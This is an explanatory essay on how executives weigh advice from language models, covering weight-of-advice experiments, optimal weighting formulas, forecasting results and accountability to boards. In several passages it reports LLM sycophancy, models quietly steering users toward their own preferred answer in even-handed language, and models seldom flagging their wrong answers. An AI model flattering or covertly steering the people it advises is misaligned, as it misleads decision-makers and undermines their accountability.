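# How executives weigh language model advice and what that does to accountability

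## Weighing advice and answering for decisions

Executives now consult large language models (LLMs) before they decide on forecasts, deals, dismissals and strategies. LLMs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text that produce answers and arguments in ordinary language. The executive still makes the decision and has to answer for it to a board, to shareholders and sometimes to a court. Psychologists have measured for decades how much advice changes people's judgments, mostly with human advisors and simple numerical questions. Scholars of law and public administration have worked out what it means to hold someone to account.

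Suppose a sales director at a garden furniture company has to tell the factory how many sets to build for the summer. She estimates demand at 100,000 sets from last year's orders and her sense of the market. Then she describes the business to an LLM and asks for a forecast. It answers 140,000 and gives a page of reasons about housing, weather and a competitor's price rise. She finds some of the reasons good and others weak, and orders 112,000.

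### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers who study advice would call the director the judge, because she makes the final decision, and the LLM the advisor, because it only recommends. Like a participant in the standard laboratory experiment, she made a first estimate that afternoon, received advice, and then made a final estimate.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version. Thirty undergraduates guessed the dates of fifteen historical events from the last three centuries. In a second round, the computer showed each student the same questions with the student's first answer and an anonymous advisor's answer, drawn at random from fifty collected earlier. The students could revise their answers, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. They weren't told the correct dates during the experiment, so they had to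 judge the advice without knowing how accurate earlier advice had been.

The result of such an experiment is a number, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

With estimates in thousands of sets, the sales director's weight is (112 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 12/40 = 0.3. She moved 30% of the way from her own figure to the LLM's. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, write the same relation as a weighted average, in which the final estimate equals weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first estimate. For the sales director, this gives 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112.

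The formula works in either direction. In Yaniv's sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. A student who settles on 1890 has moved 15 years out of 75, a weight of 0.2. (The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have been exactly right, although neither answer was close.)

Because the weight is a proportion, researchers can compare judges across different tasks. They have found that people tend to give their own first opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies, which they call egocentric discounting. They have also found algorithm aversion, where people prefer a person's judgement to a more accurate algorithm's, and algorithm appreciation, where people give the same advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm.

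### What the measure leaves out

If the LLM had also said 100,000, the formula would divide by zero and the weight would be undefined. A small gap between the first estimate and the advice can also cause problems. If the advice is 101,000 and the director rounds up to 102,000, her weight is 2, which has no sensible meaning. Yaniv treats the weight as well-defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his cases. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, set scores above 1 to 1 and negative scores to 0.

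The choice of method can change the measured weight considerably. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised forecasts after seeing advice from AI systems or a human expert. The human expert's advice got an average weight of 0.44 when measured by the ratio, excluding cases where the advice lay within five units of the first forecast. A regression that pooled all the rounds, and so gave more influence to those with wide gaps between forecast and advice, put the weight at 0.55. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue for replacing the ratio with regression models that estimate the general weight and each person's departure from it together. Most of the literature still uses the ratio, so comparing weights from two papers requires checking how each was computed.

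An average weight can also fail to match what any individual does. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. If seven out of ten executives ignore an LLM and the other three copy its figure, the mean weight is 0.3, the same as if all ten had given it a weight of 0.3, like the sales director. A company worried about people copying bad forecasts would want to know which of these two patterns it had.

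For executives, the formula's more serious gap is probably that it misses the effect of advice that agrees with them. In the first of their six experiments, Schultze and colleagues had 27 undergraduates estimate the flying distance between European capitals, then gave them computer-generated advice that differed from each estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time, which the formula scores as a weight of zero. They also became more confident in their estimates. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice moved further away, and was gone once the advice differed by 35% to 40%. So the students did use the nearby advice as confirmation, even when its weight was zero.

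A sales director who gets her own figure back from an LLM might likewise skip the call to her regional managers. Studies of LLMs can also overlook cases where the person and the model agree. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways of helping people rely on LLMs appropriately, analyses reliance only where the person's first answer differed from the model's. That is reasonable for its purpose, since a person who already agrees has nothing to switch to. But LLMs are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than a crowd of people did. If the director included her own figure of 100,000 in the question, the LLM's agreement is weak evidence that she is right, but it may still reassure her.

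The measure also requires numerical estimates. Experimenters like to ask people to estimate calories, historical dates or distances between cities because, as *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* explains, such tasks let them measure advice-taking on a continuous scale. For choices between fixed answers, such as whether to close a plant, researchers can count how often people switch to the advisor's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Neither measure works well when an executive takes two ideas and a phrase from a four-page restructuring plan. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) does evaluate managerial advice written in prose, on criteria such as whether it respects the stated constraints and whether a manager could act on it, but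 it doesn't measure how much the advice influenced anyone.

Finally, the formula requires the judge to have formed an opinion before seeing the advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) cites several laboratory studies in which people who had made no estimate of their own gave final estimates closer to the advisor's than people who had. An executive who consults an LLM before thinking about the problem has made no estimate either, so the usual experiments, in which people make an estimate first, would tend to understate the LLM's influence on her.

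### How a language model differs from other advisors

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition of advice that fits LLMs fairly well: communication about a future action, in the context of a decision, with "actual or apparent intent" to guide what the decision-maker does. Because apparent intent is enough, the definition can cover LLMs whether or not they intend anything.

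The director could have used two older sources of advice. A statistical formula fitted to ten years of sales would have given her only a figure, and the same one every time she entered the same data. A colleague in planning would have given reasons and answered questions, but might have taken days. An LLM can discuss the decision much as the colleague would, and it responds almost as quickly as the formula.

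An LLM's reasons matter because Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to judges knowing the evidence behind their own opinion but not the thinking behind the advisor's. In his experiment, judges saw only a letter identifying the advisor and a date. An LLM gives reasons for its figure without being asked, which ought to narrow that gap and, if Yaniv is right, lead judges to give the advice more weight. Those reasons may still be poor, since an LLM asked to defend 80,000 will usually produce a fluent page for that as well. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But rejecting advice on these grounds depends on readers noticing that the justification is bad, which is harder in a polished market analysis.

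Users who ask follow-up questions help shape the advice they get. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much money to give to charity. When the researchers put the decision to the LLM directly, it gave the full £97 in all 20 trials. Yet people who discussed the decision with the LLM donated no differently from people who talked to a human advisor or to nobody. The paper concludes that the model and the user jointly shape the output, so a model's answer to a single question is a poor guide to what it will advise in conversation. The donations alone do not establish this, because participants may have ignored the advice and given what they already intended to give. Still, the warning applies to executives who test a model with one question and then discuss a decision with it at length.

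Even the first reply depends on how the user puts the question. The director's opinion can easily slip into a prompt, whereas it is not an input to a sales regression. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* describes how real business problems often come with vague objectives, missing information and contradictory requirements, and an LLM will generally answer anyway. The model's own leanings also affect its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares the advice that models gave to users who leaned opposite ways on the same question. The replies drifted towards the side the model chose when forced to, often in even-handed language and without stating any disagreement. This seems at odds with the evidence of sycophancy. Perhaps a model can flatter a user while steering her towards its own view, or perhaps the balance depends on the topic. Either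 way, the director cannot easily tell how much of the 140,000 figure came from evidence about garden furniture.

Kämmer and colleagues note that advisors inside organisations usually know the decision-maker and often share a past or a future with her. The planner who recommended 140,000 will still be at the company when unsold sets fill the warehouse. An LLM has no bonus, job or reputation among colleagues to lose, and nobody can sue it, though the company that sells it may have legal duties of its own. Yaniv observes that seeking advice also means sharing responsibility for the outcome, and that accountants on complex audits ask for advice partly to make their decisions easier to justify. An LLM can help justify a decision but cannot share the blame for it, so Baines and colleagues place ultimate responsibility with the human even where the AI is better at calculating.

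### Who answers, to whom and for what

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of good conduct in which people often use the word. Bovens developed it for European public officials, but it also applies to companies.

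The sales director is in several of these relationships at once. She is the forum for her staff. If a planner pastes an LLM's forecast into a spreadsheet, she can ask why he believed it, and his next appraisal may depend on the answer. She is the actor when she answers to the board, perhaps through a chief executive, and the board answers to shareholders. Bovens would call the board and the shareholders principals, because they delegated the authority they now ask about. Courts and regulators delegated nothing to her, but they can still demand an explanation and bring about consequences such as fines, damages and, in some cases, criminal penalties. Informal consequences, such as bad press or a stalled career, also count.

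An LLM cannot take the actor's place because no forum can make it bear a consequence, although it can produce an explanation on request and write it better than most managers would. A saved chat log provides transparency in Bovens's terms, not accountability. The log becomes useful once a forum reads it and asks questions, as in the dispute over the game publisher Krafton, where a chief executive's consultations with ChatGPT came before a court.

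Under outcome accountability, a forum judges only how the decision turned out. If customers buy 90,000 sets, the director has 22,000 too many, and it makes no difference where the forecast came from. Under process accountability, the forum judges how she reached the decision: what she told the LLM, whether she checked the claim about the competitor's prices, and why she moved by 12,000 and no further. She then has to defend her use of the LLM too. That use may also make her defence harder to assess, because an LLM can write a tidy rationale afterwards that played no part in the decision. The board then has to work out whether the written reasons were her reasons at the time.

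The usual advice experiment includes very little of this. Of the 143 studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, about 82% used laboratory experiments. In the typical laboratory study, students or other laypeople with no position in an organisation decide within minutes and risk nothing worse than a smaller payment, whereas the sales director has to answer to a board. Do executives in her position give an LLM's advice the weight it deserves? And when the board asks about the 22,000 unsold sets, does the LLM's recommendation to build even more affect who can be held to account?

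## How much weight advice deserves in theory

The sales director moved 30% of the way from her own forecast of 100,000 sets towards the LLM's 140,000. Whether she moved too little or too much depends on how far off her forecasts and the LLM's usually are, and on how often both miss in the same direction. A company that knew this could calculate the best weight before selling any sets.

### Deriving the best weight

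We assume for now that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. The typical sizes of the director's and the LLM's errors, measured as standard deviations, are s1 and s2, and the correlation between the two errors is r. If r is 0, knowing that the director has overshot doesn't help us predict whether the LLM has, while if r is 1, the two errors always rise and fall together.

If she gives the advice a weight of w, the error in her final forecast is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the LLM's. Squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives

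expected squared error = (1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, and solving for w there gives

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Errors here are in thousands of sets. If the director is typically off by 20 and the LLM by 10, and their errors are unrelated, then w = 400/500 = 0.8. She should move four-fifths of the way toward the LLM's figure, to 132,000, and her typical error falls to about 9, slightly better than the LLM alone. If both are typically off by 20, w = 400/800 = 0.5, and her error falls to about 14 because some of her misses cancel the LLM's. If both are off by 20 and r is 0.8, w = 80/160 = 0.5, but her error only falls to about 19. The best weight is the same in the last two cases, but the advice helps far less when the errors are correlated.

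Her actual weight of 0.3 would have been right if the errors were unrelated and the LLM's typical error was about 31, one and a half times hers. If the LLM's typical error was 10, moving only 30% of the way toward its estimate left her with a typical error of about 14, when she could have reduced it to 9.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same rule for unrelated errors and conclude that a judge should never completely ignore either estimate. That stops being true once errors are correlated. Take an LLM that is typically off by 25 to the director's 20, with r at 0.8. The formula gives its advice a weight of exactly zero, although it is only slightly worse than she is. In the other direction, if the LLM is off by 10 and r is 0.5, the best weight is 1 and her own forecast contributes nothing. (Higher correlations push the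 formula above 1. In practice that means taking the LLM's figure, since nobody knows r well enough to go beyond it.)

The director doesn't know s1 and s2 either. Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when the judge misjudges the ratio of the two error variances, which are the squares of s1 and s2. Suppose she is typically off by 20 and the LLM by 10, but she overrates herself threefold on this ratio. She will then give the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of the correct 0.8, and her typical error will be 10.3 instead of 8.9. The increase in error is small for such a large misjudgement because the curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. A plain average of the two estimates would have given a typical error of 11.2, and her own estimate alone would have given 20. On their analysis, a plain average beats relying on either source alone until one has about three times the error variance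 of the other, or 1.7 times the typical error.

### Why an echo is reassuring

Suppose the LLM had answered 103,000 instead of 140,000. The director would probably have felt surer of her figure, as the students in the distance experiment did. How much surer she should feel depends on r, and she should feel no surer if the LLM's answer merely echoes her own estimate.

However, she cannot see r, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. She sees only how close the forecasts are, which is misleading because forecasts with correlated errors tend to agree. If each forecast has a typical error of 20, the two will typically be about 28 apart when their errors are uncorrelated, but only about 13 apart when r = 0.8. She will therefore see close agreement most often when it is the weakest evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

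r can rise because an LLM tends to agree with its user, or because it relies on her description of the situation. If she mentions the competitor's price rise but forgets that a large retailer may drop the range, the LLM's forecast will probably be too high for the same reason as hers, even if the LLM has no tendency to agree with her. Leaving her own estimate out of the prompt helps with the first problem. For the second, she has to supply facts that did not shape her estimate, or let the LLM find them.

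### What an executive's own forecast is worth

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, spent about $1.1 million to measure how well US businesses predict their own sales. Between 2019 and early 2024 they collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 firms, nearly all of them from a founder or chief executive. Each respondent predicted the firm's revenue through one large payments company over the next three months, and that company's records later showed the true figure. In most rounds a forecast within 10% of the outcome earned at least $25, and in some rounds up to $400.

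Only 18% of the forecasts came that close. Most respondents had information about orders, new products and the season, yet they would have done slightly better by repeating last quarter's sales. Among firms outside the experimental treatments, doing so would have raised the share of forecasts that came that close by about two percentage points, from 17.4%.

Forecasts were 16% too high on average. This violates the assumption that neither side is biased, but it accounts for only about 3% of the total squared error. The larger problem is that firms are biased in different directions. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, a firm's average error ranged from 37% too low at the 10th percentile to 51% too high at the 90th. Cutting every forecast by 16% would therefore help very little. A firm that kept a record of its past forecasts could do better by correcting for its own average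 error.

Executives also underestimate their own error, s1. Bloom and colleagues asked for a lowest and a highest plausible figure, and 39% of outcomes fell outside the firm's own range. In one round they asked respondents how likely they were to land within 10%, and the average answer was 63%. The variance of the outcomes that firms described was about half that of their actual errors. A judge who underestimates her own error variance by half, but correctly assesses an equally good advisor, will give the advice a weight of 0.33 when it deserves 0.5. So overconfidence could produce a good deal of egocentric discounting even without prejudice against the advisor.

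The researchers tried to improve the forecasts. Asking respondents to open a dashboard of their recent sales took less than a minute and raised the hit rate by two percentage points. Every extra $100 of reward added 0.9 points. Training and thinking through scenarios had no measurable effect, and none of the gains lasted until the next survey.

These were mostly tiny firms, with a median of two employees, and the larger ones hit the target more often. Bloom and colleagues cite an Atlanta Fed survey in which 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of those with fewer than ten. The director has a planning department, so she is probably more accurate than the typical owner in the panel, but she may be no less optimistic, since average optimism did not fall with firm size.

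### How accurate current models are

The best public evidence on LLMs' forecasting errors comes from tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance would easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team made up of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the weight an AI's advice deserves depends heavily on which AI the executive uses.

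According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving, and the institute also lists this as a weakness. The Metaculus result is stronger on this point because the professionals and bots competed in the same season. Neither contest tested models on questions whose answers were already known and could leak into the test, a fault that *AI forecasting in 2026* finds in earlier claims of AI victories.

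Advice can score well and still be useless. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price along with the question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it. A bot that copied the price would look like an excellent forecaster but wouldn't help anyone who already had the price. An LLM that repeats the director's own estimate back to her is similarly unhelpful.

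These results may not fully apply to garden furniture. The system that led ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts, which is much more than most people get by typing a question into a chat window. The tournaments also ask mostly about public events and published data series, whereas the director's sales depend on customers and orders that an LLM has no information about unless she provides it. Her company could estimate s2 by running the LLM on its next dozen forecasts and recording the errors. Still, a forecast that simply repeats last quarter's sales is easy to beat, and an LLM with the sales history ought to do so.

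An AI system clearly outperformed physicians in one test of medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. However, the physicians were generalists working alone, while hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams (Syzov, *Microsoft says its AI surpasses doctors' diagnoses in complex cases*, 2026). The study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

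A physician who disagrees with the system has to pick one of the two diagnoses, because they cannot be averaged. If both percentages hold for the same set of cases, the physician can have been right alone in at most 17% of them, since the system was wrong in 17%. At that maximum, the system was right alone in 64%. So when exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the system by nearly four to one or more, and a generalist with no special knowledge of the patient should usually defer to it.

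An average of this kind doesn't show whether a particular answer is good. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. But when each variant was asked four times, they got all sixteen answers right in 86% of the groups on average. Most wrong answers involved misreading a picture, and executives seldom want an LLM for that, but even on text-only groups the top nine models ranged from 83% to 97%.

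The test probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. About 91% of individual human answers were right on a subset of the questions. The results are still useful to someone taking advice. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so asking again exposes at most the other half. The models also usually gave no warning when they were wrong, with OpenAI's hedging in 7% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

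A weight of 0.8 or more is therefore sometimes correct. A small business owner with a poor record, asking a well-built forecasting system about a quantity it has good data on, should mostly adopt the answer. A high weight is not in itself evidence of overreliance, nor is a low one evidence of good judgement. Critics of an executive's weighting need at least rough estimates of s1, s2 and r. They can get these for forecasts and diagnoses, because the outcome eventually shows who was right. A restructuring plan may never have a clear outcome to score, and in that case the formula can help people think about the advice but can't tell them what weight to give it.

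### When another advisor expects the chatbot

So far the LLM has been the only advisor. The director also has a planner, and he has a problem of his own: he doesn't know whether she has asked an LLM as well. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models his situation. The decision-maker averages whatever figures she has, in proportion to how much she trusts each. Let x be her own estimate, A the advisor's recommendation and P the personal AI's. Set her trust in her own estimate at 1, and call her trust in the advisor a and in the AI b. Then

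decision without the AI = (x + a·A) / (1 + a)

decision with the AI = (x + a·A + b·P) / (1 + a + b)

The advisor wants the decision to match a target, which may be what he honestly believes is true. In the basic model he can predict P because he can ask the same chatbot. He knows the probability p that the executive consults it, but he must make his recommendation without knowing whether she does.

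Suppose a planner believes demand will be 90,000 and wants the director to reach the same figure. The director's own estimate is 100,000, the LLM's would be 140,000, and she gives equal weight to every estimate she has. If she doesn't consult the LLM, he has to recommend 80,000 to bring her average to 90,000. If she does consult it, he has to recommend 30,000. If the two cases are equally likely, his best compromise is about 65,000, which leaves her at about 82,000 without the LLM and 102,000 with it.

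With t = b/(1 + a), the AI's influence relative to everything else, his smallest possible loss is

expected squared miss = [p(1 − p)·t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)] × (target − P)²

The term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1, that is, when the advisor is certain whether she will consult the AI. He can then choose a recommendation that brings her exactly to the target. When he is uncertain, he has to choose one recommendation for two situations that call for different ones. The loss is greatest at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is 0.6 in the planner's case. For any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, the loss grows with her trust in the AI.

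The size of the correction increases steadily with p, but it first rises and then falls as trust in the AI grows, because an advisor whose advice carries little weight next to the AI's gains little by exaggerating.

The model's decision-maker takes every recommendation at face value, whereas a real director would ask the planner to explain a forecast of 30,000. LLM answers also vary with the prompt, and in the model unpredictability causes a further loss that no adjustment can remove. Still, a milder version of the behaviour seems quite plausible, in which an advisor who expects an optimistic second opinion makes his own a little more pessimistic.

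The accompanying experiment, the City Manager Game, tests the decision-maker's side of this. Sixty-nine participants on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They saw recommendations labelled as coming from the city's own AI system (the "enterprise AI") or from a personal AI, but the researchers had fixed all the figures in advance and used no live model. In the two rounds of the opening block that showed both recommendations, weights of 0.35 on the participant's own estimate, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI best fitted the final forecasts. These weights give a t of 0.39, with a wide interval from 0.22 to 0.60. If those weights carried over to a company, an advisor's position would be worst when the chance of consultation was a little under 60%.

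In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's figure. They saw it about half the time with four-character codes and about a quarter of the time with ten-character codes. Over the two four-character rounds, most people either saw the figure both times (29 people) or never saw it (28), and 12 saw it once. If everyone had had the same chance each time, about 34 people would have seen it once. Some people habitually consult the AI and others don't, or perhaps can't type fast enough.

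The researchers also tested a crude form of counteraction. They set the enterprise AI's figure as far to one side of the true outcome as the personal AI's was to the other, so that a simple average of the two was exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the benefit is uncertain. The adjustment also required knowing the true outcome, which planners don't know. Because no participant played the advisor, the experiment doesn't show whether human advisors would shade their recommendations this way.

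In-house lawyers and senior staff may well be tempted to exaggerate their advice to offset a chatbot's. Suppose a general counsel thinks a planned acquisition carries a serious risk of a lawsuit, and suspects that the chief executive has been reassured by a chatbot that the risk is small. If she writes a more alarming memo than she believes, and he never asked the chatbot, he may drop a good deal. If he did ask, the memo may bring him to roughly the right view, but it misrepresents her own. The board may also read the memo without having seen the chatbot's answer, and take the exaggeration as her professional opinion.

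The simplest remedy is to ask him. If his habits are like those in the experiment, she may be able to guess the answer from what he usually does. Once she knows, she can give her honest estimate and explain where the chatbot went wrong, which advisors in the model can't do because they can only send a number. But she should write down her own view before she reads the chatbot's, and should not draft it with the same chatbot. Otherwise she will start to make similar errors, and the chief executive will be paying for a second opinion that largely copies the chatbot's.

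## Experiments on advice from other people

The sales director gave the LLM's forecast a weight of 0.3, much as people in laboratory experiments treat advice from one another. Experimenters have typically drawn judges and advisors from the same pool of students, so neither had a general advantage. The judges would have been most accurate with a weight of about 0.5, but on average they stayed closer to their own estimates and so lost accuracy.

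### How far people move

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) studied why people take advice. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then tested them with advice available but no feedback on accuracy. Participants took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the bigger the difference, the more they took. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they didn't like to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility when mistakes are costly.

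An executive can reject an LLM's suggestion without hurting anyone's feelings, and she can't really share responsibility with it. Her main reason to listen is then the hope of being more accurate, so on this account she should take less advice from an LLM than from an equally good colleague.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied egocentric discounting and the reputations advisors acquire over repeated exchanges. They found that advisors lost good reputations more easily than they gained them. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the average weight people placed on advice in these early experiments was commonly between 0.2 and 0.3.

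Later studies have found somewhat higher weights. A meta-analysis of 53 articles (129 samples, 17,296 participants) found an average of 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure is probably a little lower, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the literature. Scoring a move away from the advice as zero also raises the average. Chance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the results. The rest comes from differences between studies and between conditions within them, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

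The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. Judges gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors described as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. When judges had no useful information about the advisor, the average weight was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Forecasting demand for garden furniture is more like forecasting stocks than estimating the distance between two cities, so the director's 0.3 was low by this standard.

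Age, gender and national culture did not predict how much weight people gave advice, and student samples did not differ reliably from others. This is only weak evidence that the results apply to executives, since few of the non-students ran companies. The setting is a bigger problem, because judge and advisor communicated through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples and met face to face in only two. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a chief executive weighs her finance director's advice in person. An executive typing a question to an LLM is in a situation closer to the standard experiment.

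A mean weight near 0.3 can hide a mix of people who average their own estimate with the advice and people who ignore the advice, as with the seven executives who ignored an LLM and the three who copied it. Soll and Larrick examined how common each response is in four experiments published in 2009. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary of the data, judges chose one of the two estimates in close to 50% of cases, averaged them in about 20%, and weighted them in some other way in over 30%.

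Choosing one estimate usually beats averaging the two only when one source is far more accurate. Soll and Larrick's model also includes how likely the judge is to notice which source is better and how much the two sources' information overlaps.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, have since analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, judges most often compromised and seldom adopted the advice outright. But the results varied widely, and in some studies judges ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

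### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv thinks judges give advice too little weight because they don't know the advisor's reasons. Other psychologists think it is because judges believe they are better at the task than other people. Anchoring could also produce the effect if judges start from the first number they have in mind and adjust it too little.

Some of the evidence fits more than one of these explanations. Yaniv found that more knowledgeable students discounted advice more. This fits his account, because they had more reasons to draw on, but they also had better grounds for thinking themselves superior.

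A judge who believes she judges better than others can also keep that belief when an advisor disagrees, since she will take the disagreement as a sign that the advisor is wrong. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, object that this doesn't explain why she would initially trust herself over a random person on a subject neither knows much about. They count at least 45 studies in which people clearly gave too little weight to information from others.

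In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes compared people who revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's with people who combined the estimates of others. The second group tended to average the estimates, while the first often ignored the advice, even though both had identical feedback about past accuracy. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither access to reasons nor a belief in one's superiority adequately explained the extra weight people gave themselves. Anchoring doesn't fit very well either, because it predicts that most people will move a little, and many don't move at all.

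The experiment also suggests that executives would still show some egocentric discounting however good the LLM's reasons were, because one of the two forecasts would be their own.

People can use advice better when they have no opinion of their own. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Participants whom the researchers kept from forming their own opinion were more accurate than those who could form one first. The participants had no special knowledge of calories, whereas the director knows things about her customers that an LLM doesn't, so she should still think for herself. But she could give both forecasts to a colleague with no attachment to either and ask him to combine them.

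Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks in a laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, argues that participants bring habits from a world in which trusting others too much can be very harmful. This seems especially plausible for executives, who get a lot of advice from people seeking a budget, a fee or a promotion. An LLM has none of these to gain, which might justify discounting its advice less. But LLMs tend to flatter users, which is a different reason for caution.

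### What makes people listen more

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reviews earlier experiments on what leads people to give advice more weight. The experiments found that people listen more when the task is difficult, when the advice was costly to obtain, when the advisor knows more than they do, and when the advisor expresses confidence.

The effect of cost is hard to defend, because paying for a forecast doesn't make it more accurate. An executive might be swayed by a consultancy's forecast partly because of its fee, then dismiss the same forecast from an LLM that costs almost nothing to use. This example extrapolates from small laboratory payments. The evidence also calls for some caution because Gino is an author of three of the four papers that the review cites for the effects of difficulty and cost. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after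 concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. For difficulty, at least, the meta-analysis offers broader support, since it found that people gave more weight to advice on uncertain questions.

Expressed confidence is probably the most important of these influences for LLMs. It is a reasonable if imperfect guide to a human advisor's accuracy. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) notes that the two are positively correlated, though often weakly. A planner who is certain about a forecast has probably checked something, and he will lose credibility if he is wrong. An LLM can sound just as certain with almost no evidence, and the models that Kelly and colleagues tested seldom hedged on the questions they failed. An executive who judges an LLM's confidence as she would a colleague's will therefore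 tend to give its weak answers too much weight.

It is hard to say from these experiments how much too much weight people give to advice. The advice was mostly just a number, so the experiments don't show what effect adding a page of persuasive prose would have. They also don't reproduce the way advisors in a company earn their reputations. An advisor who is confidently wrong about a quiz question can be found out within minutes, but it may take years to learn that an acquisition was a mistake.

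Advice can also change how sure the judge is. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes between revising a best guess and revising the probabilities of different outcomes, and examines when advice makes overconfidence worse. The director's weight of 0.3 measures only how far the advice moved her best guess. If the LLM also convinced her that sales below 100,000 were very unlikely, she might cancel an option to delay part of the production run. She would still order 112,000 sets, but she could be left with more unsold sets if demand turned out to be 90,000.

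### Why powerful people take less advice

Unlike the students in most of these experiments, executives have power over other people. See and colleagues proposed that power makes people more confident in their own judgment, and that this confidence makes them take less advice. They tested this in four studies.

The first study came closest to a real workplace. The 208 participants were about to start a graduate business programme, and most were still working full-time. On average, they were 28 years old and had seven direct reports. They rated their own confidence and power, including control over pay, hiring and firing. An average of four coworkers per participant rated how far that person took colleagues' opinions into account. The raw correlation between power and advice taking was −0.09, which chance could easily produce. After the researchers controlled for gender, time spent working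 together and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader, the standardised coefficient was −0.12 (p = 0.03). This relationship is weak, and it concerns coworkers' impressions rather than any measured decision.

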